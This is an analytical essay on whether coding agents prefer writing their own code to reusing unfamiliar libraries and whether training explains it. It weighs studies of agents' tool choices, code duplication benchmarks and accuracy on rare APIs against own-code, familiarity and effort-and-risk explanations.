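# Do language models prefer writing their own code to reusing unfamiliar libraries, and could training explain it?

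## Background: libraries, training and what the question asks

A software library is packaged code that other programs can call. Programmers use libraries to avoid rewriting code for common tasks, such as sorting a list, parsing a date or encrypting a password. Language models can use libraries too, but they often write a function that an existing library, or another file in the same project, already provides. It is hard to judge whether they prefer to do this, and whether training could have caused it, without first knowing what calling someone else's code involves.

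### Libraries and how programs reach them

A program uses a library through its API (application programming interface), which consists of the names, arguments and behaviour that a caller has to know. US Supreme Court Justice Breyer (2021), in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*, illustrated this with a line of Java that finds the larger of two integers, `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`. The line names a package, a class within it and a method within that, and the API links those names to the code that does the comparing. The programmer has to get the names right but doesn't need to know that code, which may be hundreds of lines long for a single task. Google wrote its own working code for Android but copied the names and groupings of 37 Java packages, because programmers already knew them and would otherwise have had to learn a new system.

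A dependency is outside code that a program calls. Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, described how adding one leaves the work of designing, testing and maintaining that code to someone else, often a stranger, and exposes the program to that person's mistakes. When programmers fetched libraries by hand, only large ones were worth the effort. Package managers, which download and install dependencies automatically, made tiny ones worthwhile too. Cox's example is `escape-string-regexp`, an eight-line JavaScript package that almost a thousand other packages explicitly depended on in January 2019. Most programmers could write those eight lines themselves, and Cox quotes a proverb from users of the Go language in favour of doing so: "A little copying is better than a little dependency."

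Using an outside library normally takes two steps, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* page distinguishes them. The command `pip install numpy` puts the software on the machine, and the line `import numpy` makes it available to a program. The names used in the two steps can differ. For example, the image library Pillow is installed as `Pillow` but imported as `PIL`, which a programmer couldn't infer from the rules of Python. A project usually lists its dependencies in a file called a manifest. The standard library comes with the language and needs no installation.

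Coding agents import libraries far more often than they add dependencies to a project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to public projects. In 29.5% of them, the agent's new code imported at least one library, but only 1.3% added a dependency to the manifest. Twist and Zhang point out that no one has established how often a developer ought to import, so we can't tell from either figure whether agents reuse libraries too much or too little.

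Projects also contain reusable code of their own. A repository, meaning a project's files and their history, includes modules that its developers wrote for each other. In a chapter on dependency management hosted by the company's Abseil project, Google engineers distinguish internal code from outside code by whether the same organisation manages it. Developers can read their own organisation's code, see who uses it and fix it, whereas changes to outside code come from people who cannot see what they might break. It is not always clear from the code itself which kind it is. Twist and Zhang dropped the Rust language from their study because they could not tell a project's internal packages from outside ones. The two kinds also differ for a language model, because a popular outside library appears in a great many public files and a company's private module appears in none.

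### What each stage of training shows a model

Models learn in stages and encounter libraries differently at each. Developers have not fully settled on names for these stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" lacks a standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the pretraining before it and longer than the fine-tuning after it.

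In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text and public code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically run this stage on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and that the data has historically presented code as individual files. A file that uses a library contains an import line and some calls, but the code that implements those calls is usually in another file. So the model gets a lot of practice at calling popular libraries but little or none at calling a module that only one project uses. The data also has a cutoff date, which the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives as 30 September 2025 for Alibaba's coding model. An interface published later is missing from that model's data, however popular it has since become.

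Models first train on whole repositories during midtraining. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA used stretches of about 256,000 tokens, long enough for the model to predict a call from a definition tens of thousands of tokens earlier. Whole repositories made up 20% of the training tokens, proposed changes with their surrounding code 40.8%, and recordings of agents at work 10%. Many public repositories are collections of scripts or exercises that never import one another, so the team kept only those in which imports linked at least 20% of the code files to another file in the repository (10% for Ruby). Qwen Team used about 600 billion tokens of repository-level code at this stage and found it more useful than single files.

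Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Qwen Team used in-house material, questions and answers based on documentation, and step-by-step agent sessions that had passed an execution check. Singhal and colleagues describe the data for this stage more generally as mostly synthetic chat. These examples may explain a library using its documentation. They may also include recorded sessions in which the person or model producing the session has already decided whether to call the library. An execution check accepts working code whether it calls the library or reimplements what the library does.

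The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, an automatic check such as a set of unit tests scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Qwen Team, much earlier work concentrated on competitive programming, whose problems can be solved with just the language and its standard library. Qwen Team added many tasks that call standard or third-party APIs. For longer software engineering tasks, the model worked in a live environment, and the team left the network connected partly so that the model could install packages. The model was rewarded for completing the task and penalised for running out of turns and for malformed commands.

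### What an agent and its harness add

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first such systems to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025.

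The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. Anthropic uses the word this way in its glossary, where Claude Code is the harness around its model, Claude. The harness repeats a cycle of gathering information, acting and checking the result until the task is done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the model can access through the harness, including the project's files and any command the user could run, such as a package manager. Unlike a model answering from memory, an agent can therefore search a repository for an existing function, read the documentation of a library that was absent from its training, install the library and test whether a call works.

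*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, because it alters the available tools or the information the model receives. The effects of model and harness are also hard to separate because developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* observes. A result from one model in one harness may therefore be due to the model, the harness or the combination. To address this, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, paired each of four models with each of two harnesses. One harness offered only a command line, and the other had separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

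### One function, three options

When a program needs a function, a model can write it, call a familiar library or call an unfamiliar one, whose interface appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) place the tools of code-writing models on a similar scale, from functions built into the language, to external libraries, to special-purpose functions that are usually absent from training data. They assume that models are less familiar with each successive category, but do not measure this.

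A model can write a call to a familiar library from memory, but it has to find and read about an unfamiliar one first, and perhaps install it. Writing new code (called reimplementation when something suitable already exists) skips those steps but leaves the project with more code to maintain. "Unfamiliar" here covers both a package released last week and a company's ten-year-old internal module. Most private modules are unfamiliar in this sense, so an agent that bypasses them may be avoiding reuse in general or only reuse of code it doesn't know.

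Suppose a web service queries a database for product prices on every request. Its owner asks an agent to add a cache, which stores recent results so the service doesn't have to repeat the query. The agent writes thirty lines of new Python that keep each price for five minutes. The tests pass, but the repository already had a module for storing results, `memo.py`, and there are public packages that do the same job.

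The agent may not have known that `memo.py` existed, because `memo.py` wasn't in its training data and it never looked through the files. Or it may have searched the files for the word "cache", found nothing because the module's author had called it a memo, and reasonably concluded that it had to write one. It may also have opened `memo.py`, been able to call it correctly, and written thirty lines anyway because that is what it usually does. Only this third case should be called habit. Sometimes new code is the right answer. For example, `memo.py` might never discard old entries, so that customers would see last month's prices, and a public package would add a dependency to save thirty lines. Experienced engineers find it hard to judge when new code is better. The Google engineers in Abseil's chapter say they have no perfect formula for when to import and when to reimplement, and that they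 get it wrong more often than not.

All four stories end in the same thirty lines. Counting rewrites in finished code cannot tell them apart.

### Preference and inability

A preference here means a tendency to choose one option when the model could succeed with either. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about wants or feelings. If the agent did not find `memo.py`, or found it but could not call it correctly, its rewrite shows an inability, not a preference. Better search or documentation may fix an inability without changing a preference.

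Ma and colleagues built part of this distinction into their measurements. For each task, they took the existing functions that a reference solution calls and recorded which ones the agent read and which it called. They count a function the agent neither read nor called as a gap in exploration, and one it read but did not call as a gap in execution. They interpret the second kind as the agent seeing the code and choosing not to use it. This goes slightly beyond the measurement, because a function counts as read if the agent viewed a single line of its body, which does not show that the agent could have used it successfully. A stricter test would be to require the agent to use the existing code and check whether it still completed the task.

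The rarity of new dependencies raises the same problem. The 1.3% may reflect practical limits rather than reluctance, since Twist and Zhang note that agents often struggle to install packages and resolve conflicts between them. The distinction is also unclear when a model can use a library, but less reliably than it can write its own code. If its own code works 99 times in 100 and its calls to the library work 80 times, writing the code is more likely to succeed. Whether to call that choice a preference or good sense depends on its other drawbacks.

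### Three views of the behaviour

The own-code view is that models tend to write functions themselves, even when they could call a familiar library that does the job. The familiarity view is that models tend to use whatever appeared often in training, so they readily call well-known libraries and write their own code mainly when the alternative is unfamiliar. The effort-and-risk view is that models' choices reflect, more or less sensibly, the effort and risk of each option, and that new code is often the easier or safer one.

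All three predict plenty of reimplementation in private repositories, which is why observations from such repositories settle so little. They part when the circumstances change:

| Situation | Own-code view | Familiarity view | Cost view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known library is installed and fits the task | Model still tends to write its own | Model calls the library | Model calls the library unless the function is trivial |
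| An unfamiliar module fits, and its documentation is in front of the model | Model writes its own | Model writes its own or turns to a familiar library | Model calls the module if that is cheaper than writing |
| The function becomes longer and harder to get right | Lean towards writing persists | Choice changes little while familiarity stays the same | Choice shifts towards reuse |

The three views also point to different parts of training. In the own-code view, the suspected cause is reinforcement learning, especially on self-contained tasks with no outside library to call. In the familiarity view, it is the training data, and how often each interface appears in it. The cost view doesn't require a fault in training, though a model could still have learned the trade-offs of one setting and applied them in another where they no longer hold.

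## The case that coding agents lean towards writing their own code

The best evidence that coding agents lean towards writing their own code comes from agents that were free to choose. A model may bypass a company's private module because the module wasn't in its training data. But if a model writes its own version of a product that appears throughout its training data and that it can name, unfamiliarity doesn't explain the choice. Amplifying, a company that measures which software tools AI models pick, published three studies in 2026 that come close to testing this.

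### Open-ended requests to two agents

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 100 requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication", with five wordings for each of 20 categories. They used four small, new projects: a project-management website, a data-processing service in Python, an invoicing app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. They left out categories that didn't apply to a project. They tested three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), made each request three times, and reset the project after every answer. A separate Claude agent then read the 2,430 answers and could identify the main tool chosen in 2,073 of them.

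Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of adopting a named product or library in 252 of those 2,073 answers, a custom-code share of 12%. Custom code was the most common single answer, ahead of GitHub Actions (a service that runs a project's tests automatically) with 152. Custom code had an advantage in this comparison because it could be chosen in any category, and GitHub Actions in only one. The custom-code share also varied widely by category. Claude Code wrote its own feature flags (switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new release) 69% of the time and its own login system 48% of the time. But it chose Stripe for payments 91% of the time and GitHub Actions for automated testing 94% of the time, so it did not avoid other people's software in general.

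Claude often wrote its own feature flags even though it knew of services that provide them. Amplifying's *Feature Flags* page reports that Claude wrote its own flags in 55 of 80 answers and chose LaunchDarkly, the best-known service, in 17. In the same answers, it recommended Flagsmith as a second choice 17 times, and PostHog and Unleash 16 times each. It named eight competing services in all.

OpenAI's coding agent also often writes its own code. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with Codex running GPT-5.3, using five projects and 12 categories. Codex wrote custom code in 28% of its answers and Claude Code in 33%. Custom code was the most common answer from both agents in six categories, including storing passwords and keys, and limiting how many requests a user can make. The gap between the agents was wider in some categories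 than it was overall. Claude Code wrote its own system for deciding which users may do what 81% of the time, compared with 55% for Codex. Codex wrote its own code for text messages and push notifications 27% of the time, compared with 16% for Claude Code.

Most of the categories were new, and Amplifying had added projects in Go and Ruby, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.6 wrote more custom code in March than in February.

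### The rise from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5

In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the February requests with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The custom-code share had roughly doubled, from 11% for Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% for Fable 5. Amplifying gave these shares for the categories in which custom code was common:

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
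|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Error tracking and logging | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Login systems | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

Unfamiliarity does not easily explain the caching results. The usual product for caching is Redis, a program released in 2009 that keeps data in memory and serves it to other programs. In the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Redis in 93% of its caching answers. Fable 5 wrote its own cache in 16 of 28 answers across two projects. All 16 named Redis as the later replacement, so they can't be explained by Fable not knowing that Redis exists. In one of them, Fable's stated reason was that the project had no Redis server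 and ran as a single process, so a cache in the program's own memory was the right fit.

Fable did the same with other products, though less consistently. It left a note naming a specific product as the upgrade for 53 of its 163 pieces of custom code. It named Sentry, a commercial error-tracking service, in 11 of its 25 home-made error trackers, but named no products for its home-made forms and styling. In one login system, Fable explained that Supabase, a hosted database and login service, needed an account and keys that only the user could create. That obstacle would have stopped even an agent that preferred Supabase, so it doesn't show a lean towards writing new code.

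How much the models changed is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Amplifying says the rise holds in each category, but the email share ended almost where it began, and the feature-flag share peaked with Opus 4.6. Most of the growth was in caching, error tracking, and forms.

A bigger problem is that Amplifying tested the models in two rounds. It ran the three older models in February, on version 2.1.39 of Claude Code, and the two newer ones about four months later, on a version it doesn't specify. A newer harness might have included, for example, an instruction to keep solutions simple. The largest step in the overall share, from 13.7% to 20.5%, falls between the two rounds. Amplifying regards the close match between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as its strongest evidence that the model generation is responsible, because both trained on data up to January 2026. But Amplifying also tested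 both in the later round, so a change in the harness would have produced the same match. Rerunning Opus 4.6 in the newer harness would show whether the model or the harness caused the increase.

The harness does not explain all of the rise. In February, Ong and Vikati tested the three models on the same harness version, and the custom share for caching went from 0% to 27% to 33% across them. But each caching figure comes from only about 26 answers, and the overall custom share rose by less than three points.

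The counting method also changed, but not enough to undo the result. Ong and Vikati calculated Sonnet 4.5's share as 9.5% of all 810 of its answers, while the later figure of 11% counts only answers with an identifiable tool. Counted over all answers, Fable 5's share is 20.1%, still about double Sonnet 4.5's. However, more answers could be classified in the later round. The February extraction found a main tool in only 80 of 135 feature-flag answers, while the later one found a tool in all 45 of Fable's. Claude wrote its own flags about 70% of the time in both rounds, so the extra classifiable answers raised the total without any change in behaviour. They account for roughly a sixth of the increase over the February average.

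### Libraries, services and the wording of a request

Many of the products Claude passed over are not libraries. Redis is a server that somebody has to run, and LaunchDarkly is a hosted service that needs an account. Declining either is weak evidence of whether a model will call a package it could install with one command.

A better comparison is `cachetools`, a Python library that keeps a cache inside the program and needs no server. In February, Opus 4.5 chose `cachetools` in 38% of its Python caching answers and wrote its own cache in 15%. Opus 4.6, in the same harness, chose `cachetools` in 14% and wrote its own in 50%. These percentages come from 13 answers by Opus 4.5 and 14 by Opus 4.6, so a few different choices would change them a lot. Still, they are the clearest sign in Amplifying's data of a model writing code that an ordinary library provides. Fable 5 later wrote its own cache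 for the same project as a class called `TTLCache`, which is also the name of a class in `cachetools`.

For other tasks, the agents usually chose an established library. Codex chose Rack::Attack for limiting requests in the Ruby project in 80% of answers, and Claude Code did so in 73%. Fable 5 always chose pytest for testing the Python project. Amplifying suggests that models replace products that a small amount of code can imitate and keep those that would be hard to rebuild quickly. If so, the lean towards writing their own code weakens as the job gets harder. Of the two views, only the effort-and-risk view predicts this.

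The "custom" label is also loose. Ong and Vikati counted every Python login system in February as custom, but that code relied on `passlib` and `python-jose`, libraries that hash passwords and handle signed login tokens. Meanwhile, Amplifying presents one Sonnet 4.5 answer as choosing Redis, though the answer also proposed writing a new cache-manager class and an in-memory fallback. The custom-code share therefore reflects whether an agent adopted a recognisable product for the main job, not how much existing code it called. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom answers by hand, they judged that about 80% were built from scratch. If that rate applied to all 252 custom answers, the February share would fall from 12% to about 10%.

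The wording of the request also matters a great deal. When a request asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable 5 chose PostHog nine times out of nine, which means it wrote its own flags in 32 of the other 36 answers. In February, Opus 4.6 wrote its own flags in 78% of the answers that could be classified. In the March comparison with Codex, its share was 41%. The March category also included experiments, and at least one request in it asked for the best "platform". The projects differed too, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. The lean towards custom code looks like a default for requests that leave the choice open, and a few words from the user can override it.

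All of the projects were new and small, with no existing users or servers, which favours simple home-made code. An agent adding a cache to a large system that already runs Redis faces a different choice, and Amplifying did not test such cases. It also did not give the same requests to human programmers, so nobody can tell from these studies whether 12% or 21% is high.

Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells private versions of these benchmarks to companies that make software tools, and a finding that AI models are replacing their products gives those companies a reason to buy. This interest is a reason to pay more attention to the counts than to the conclusions Amplifying draws for vendors. Others can check the counts, because Amplifying has released the prompts, answers and analysis code from the February study.

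### Packages and changes in real projects

One anecdote does concern ordinary packages. *Claude rewrites 3,000 lines of Python instead of importing existing libraries*, by firef1y1203 on the aggregator Feedbagel, describes a developer who asked Claude Opus 4.7 to fix typos on fan-run wikis. By the end of the day, Claude had written about 3,000 lines of code that did the work of `pywikibot`, which edits wikis, and `mwparserfromhell`, which parses their markup. It had also replaced Wikipedia's existing set of typo-correction rules with a dictionary of 18 entries. This is a single case told second-hand. Because Claude never searched the web for existing packages, it is unclear whether it had considered the packages and rejected them or had never thought of them.

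Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, provide evidence on a much larger scale. Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a dependency. This is weak support for the own-code view, because most changes to an established project probably don't need a new package. The paper's 29.5% figure for imports also counts only new ones. It leaves out cases where an agent called a library that the file already imported, so agents used libraries more often than the figure implies.

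The figures vary widely by language, which also counts against a single general tendency. Agents imported libraries in 45.5% of C# pull requests and 12.6% of those in Go, a language with a strong standard library whose users tend to avoid dependencies. They added dependencies in 6.1% of C# pull requests and 0.1% of TypeScript and JavaScript ones (nine of 7,480), which is surprisingly low for an ecosystem known for its many tiny packages. Twist and Zhang identified dependencies by matching text patterns, which they warn can miss unusual cases, so the true number may be higher. The dependencies that agents added were mostly tools for testing and development rather than code that the finished program would call.

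Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, come closer to measuring reimplementation, and they do have a human comparison. They examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents, some written by people and some by coding agents. They looked for new functions that do the same job as an existing one in different words, which ordinary tools for detecting copied code tend to miss. A model called CodeSage-Large turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. Huang and colleagues then compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the repository, and took the closest match as the score for the whole pull request:

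`redundancy(P) = max over new f and existing g of cos(v(f), v(g))`

Here `v(f)` is the vector for function `f`, and `cos` is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Huang and colleagues used a separate tool to exclude functions that someone had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a statistically significant difference and a ratio of 1.87.

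The ratio of 1.87 is large, but it compares average similarity scores, not how often agents reimplemented existing code. Both averages are oddly low, given that each score is a maximum over every function in a sizeable repository and most functions resemble at least one other to some degree. The most likely reason is that many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If so, part of the gap may only mean that agents' pull requests added functions more often. A pull request with ten new functions also has ten chances of a close match, and Huang and colleagues report no adjustment for the number of functions added. In their wider sample of 3,858 pull requests, agents and people added about the same number of lines per file (23.8 and 23.0), which is somewhat reassuring, but line counts don't show how many functions were added.

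A high score also doesn't show that the agent could have called the older function. Two functions may look alike but be unable to replace each other because they send requests to different services. The result comes from one repository, crewAI, and supports the narrower claim that agents' changes there more often contained something resembling existing code. Reviewers did not seem to object. In the wider sample, their comments showed less anger and disgust on agents' pull requests than on people's.

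### Duplicating their own functions

An agent can miss an existing function because the repository is large and other people wrote it, but this explanation is weaker when the agent wrote the whole program itself. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 36 programming problems split into 196 stages. The agent starts with an empty folder and builds a small program, such as a tool for searching code. At each later stage, it receives a new specification and has to extend the program. It keeps its files but not the earlier conversation, so it has to read its own code to know what is there. The specifications describe only what the program should do and leave its internal structure to the agent.

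Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, mostly in their makers' own harnesses. They defined a program's verbosity as the share of its lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents' programs and 0.19 for 473 public Python repositories, only 18 of which exceeded the agents' average. Duplication rose by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

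Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* gives an example of such duplication from an earlier, smaller run of the benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 extended an electronic circuit simulator over eight stages. At the third stage, Claude wrote a 65-line function, `parse_literal`, to read numbers from text. When the fourth stage required the program to accept `X`, meaning an unknown value, Claude wrote a second function of 75 lines with the same structure and many of the same error messages. Orlanski estimates that adding one option to the original would have saved more than 60 lines. Claude kept both versions to the end, while adding over 4,500 lines of other code. It also made a near-copy of the 150-line class that ran the simulation.

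The resemblance suggests that Claude had seen the original, so failed search probably wasn't the cause. This isn't certain, because the same model could write nearly the same function twice without looking. More importantly, `parse_literal` rejected `X`, so Claude couldn't have reused it without editing it. Other parts of the program depended on that function, and a mistake could have broken working features. Copying is the cautious choice in the short run. This differs from ignoring a library that already does exactly what is needed, so results like this one are stronger evidence of reluctance to restructure code than of reluctance to call it.

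The comparison with human code also has limits. Orlanski and colleagues found that verbosity grew about seven times faster per stage for agents than per commit for people, but each stage added a whole feature, while a commit can be a few lines. The agents' programs were also new, whereas the public repositories were often mature. The difference in the overall level of verbosity is more convincing, because it held for hobby projects with few users as well as for major frameworks.

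Unlike Amplifying's custom-code share, verbosity did not rise steadily with newer models. It fell from 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.32 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.43 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 0.48 for Opus 4.7. More recent models may differ. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) includes the later Opus 5.5 in a similar benchmark, but scores only whether each stage works.

Orlanski and colleagues also gave three OpenAI models a prompt listing the kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. Verbosity fell by between 27% and 36%, so at least part of the excess was a default the models could change, not a limit on their ability. Verbosity still tended to grow as the programs did. With the prompt, some models also passed every test at fewer stages. GPT-5.5's share of such stages fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

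## The case that models lean towards whatever is familiar

Claude Code usually wrote its own feature flags, yet it chose Stripe for payments nine times out of ten. The familiarity view explains both choices by a model's tendency to produce whatever most often went with similar requests in its training data, with no separate preference for its own code. If this is right, a model should normally choose a well-known library over writing its own code to do the same job.

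### Popular libraries in tasks that don't need them

Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, recorded which libraries eight models used when nobody named one. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and were released between 2022 and 2024. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems with reference solutions. Twist and colleagues removed every task whose description mentioned a library that its solution uses, which left 525. Each model answered each task three times and was told to import at least one external library.

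All eight models used NumPy (for numerical arrays), pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) more than any other libraries. To judge whether a task needed a library, Twist and colleagues checked whether the reference solution used it. Depending on the model, 35% to 45% of the tasks in which the model imported NumPy had a reference solution without it. The widely quoted "45% of cases" is a share of the tasks in which a model imported NumPy, not of all tasks. The equivalent share was about a fifth for pandas and Matplotlib, and less than a tenth for the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

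A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so some of these imports were probably reasonable. But Twist and colleagues also found models importing NumPy for simple calculations. One task asks for the mean of each list in a dictionary, which plain Python can compute with `sum(x) / len(x)`. A model that preferred writing its own code should do so here, because the code is so short.

Because the original prompt told the models to import a library, Twist and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with softer instructions. When the prompt made external libraries optional or didn't mention them, the models used the common ones about as often as before, and sometimes more often. Use dropped clearly only when the prompt told them to keep to the standard library unless strictly necessary. This follow-up is better evidence than the 45% figure on whether models prefer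 their own code to libraries, because the models were free to write the code themselves and still imported a library. But it covers only two models from 2024, and many BigCodeBench tasks involve data analysis, where most programmers would import a library too.

The models also tended to choose older libraries over newer alternatives. They used pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a faster-growing library from 2020 with similar functions. When Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code for a web server, 88% of answers used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which dates from 2018. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, using FastAPI in 48% of its answers and Flask in 39%. Its training data ran to July 2024, later than that of most of the other models, so it probably included more FastAPI code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the more capable models in the group,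 and the study can't separate the effect of capability from that of later training data.

Two findings fit this view less well. For distributed computing (splitting a job across several machines), the models chose Dask in 52% of answers and Celery in 0.4%, although Celery is six years older and has more GitHub stars, the bookmarks users give to projects they like. Stars are a poor measure of how much code in the training data uses a library, and model developers rarely publish that data, so nobody can check whether Dask was more familiar to the models. Twist and colleagues also point out that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, out of thousands in wide use. But the reference solutions for the same tasks used 34, so the models' range was about as wide as the tasks required.

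Some of the figures could even support the view that models prefer to write their own code. The reference solutions for 62 tasks used SciPy, a library for scientific calculations, but the models imported it in only 22 to 47 of those tasks. The counts don't show whether the models used NumPy instead or wrote the calculations themselves.

Other studies also found that models favour established libraries. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), which drew on the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, found that the typical library that models recommended had nearly 7,000 GitHub stars and was more than seven years old. An experienced programmer might recommend similar libraries, since good ones tend to last and become popular. Coding agents may also use a wider range of libraries than models answering a single prompt. Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 different external libraries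 in agents' pull requests, where an agent can often see from existing code what the project already uses.

### Languages, and advice the models didn't follow

Familiarity and knowledge are easier to tell apart in the choice of programming language. Twist and colleagues chose five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, because it runs slowly or handles parallel work badly. The projects included a low-latency trading platform and a library for running tasks in parallel. They asked the eight models to write the initial code for each project, and each model answered each request 100 times.

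Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and JavaScript in eight. No model used Rust, a fast language that suits several of these projects. One could dispute the judgement that Python is unsuitable, since a request for "initial code" could reasonably lead to a quick prototype. But the models' own recommendations mostly supported that judgement. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to list the best languages for each project, the first choice matched the language they used most in only seven of the 40 combinations.

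They then asked two of the models to rank the languages before writing any code. GPT-4o-mini's answers changed as follows:

| Project | Language it ranked first | Most used without a list | Most used after making a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server for many users at once | Go | JavaScript (73%) | Go (98%) |
| Cross-platform app with a graphical interface | JavaScript | JavaScript (72%) | JavaScript (96%) |
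| Low-latency trading platform | C++ | Python (100%) | C++ (100%) |
| Parallel task library | C++ | Python (99%) | Rust (61%) |
| System-level program | C | Python (81%) | C (100%) |

On the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini went from always writing Python to always writing C++. It could already name C++ as the better language, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it first wrote Python. Qwen-2.5-Coder made the same switch on that project, but for the graphical app it kept writing mostly Dart after listing the options, even though it had ranked C# first.

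This looks more like a default than a considered choice, and adding a sentence to the prompt was enough to change it. It is less clear whether it meets the stricter definition of a preference, because Twist and colleagues recorded which language each answer used, not whether the program worked. If GPT-4o-mini wrote Python much more reliably than C++, using Python was safer than using the language it recommended.

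They also compared the full rankings of recommended and used technologies with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and -1 when one reverses the other. The rankings agreed moderately for some library tasks but showed no statistically significant agreement for languages. The language result means little on its own, because a model often used only one or two languages for a project, leaving the rest tied for last. The direct count of seven matches in 40 is easier to interpret.

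### Rare interfaces and failed calls

Models also make more mistakes with rare interfaces. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, testing models available in 2024 on a benchmark called CloudAPIBench. Each of its 622 short Python tasks stops just before a call to a particular function of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. A comment describes what the call should do, and the model has to write the call.

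Jain and colleagues estimated how familiar each function was by counting its appearances in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They called a function rare if it appeared at most 10 times, and common if it appeared more than 100 times. To check an answer, they built a dummy function with the same name and arguments as the real one and tested whether the model's call fitted it. These are the percentages of calls that did:

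| Model | Common (over 100) | Medium (11 to 100) | Rare (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |

All three models did well on common functions and badly on rare ones. They differed most on the functions in between, where GPT-4o, the strongest model, beat the smallest by 41 points, compared with nine points on common functions. Better models seem to need fewer examples, which suggests that they can call a wider range of interfaces from memory.

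Documentation closed much of the gap. When Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B the name and arguments of the right function, about 50 tokens of text, its overall score rose from 41.8% to 86.8%. When they used a search tool that found the right page only half the time, the score on rare functions still rose from 11.6% to 46.1%, but the score on common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%, because irrelevant documentation caused the model to get calls wrong that it could already make.

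These tasks dictated which function to call, so they measure ability rather than choice. Familiarity can also affect which of two calls a model makes within a library it knows. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, studied 145 functions that popular Python libraries had deprecated, meaning that their maintainers advised against using them and offered replacements. For example, PyTorch, a neural network library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` and later with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. All seven models in the study sometimes wrote the outdated call, which the study attributes partly to the old calls in their training data. The models also behaved very differently depending on the surrounding code, that is, whether they were completing functions that programmers had written for the old version or the new one.

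Tests on later models show a broadly similar pattern. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Gu, Liang and colleagues gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, solved 79.8% at the first attempt in Python but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, two languages with little public code. Most of the Erlang and Racket failures were programs that did not compile. But DeepSeek-V3 also solved 76.8% in Go, which has about a quarter as many well-starred GitHub projects as Python. A strong model therefore seems to do much worse mainly when examples are very scarce, and only slightly worse when a language is somewhat less popular.

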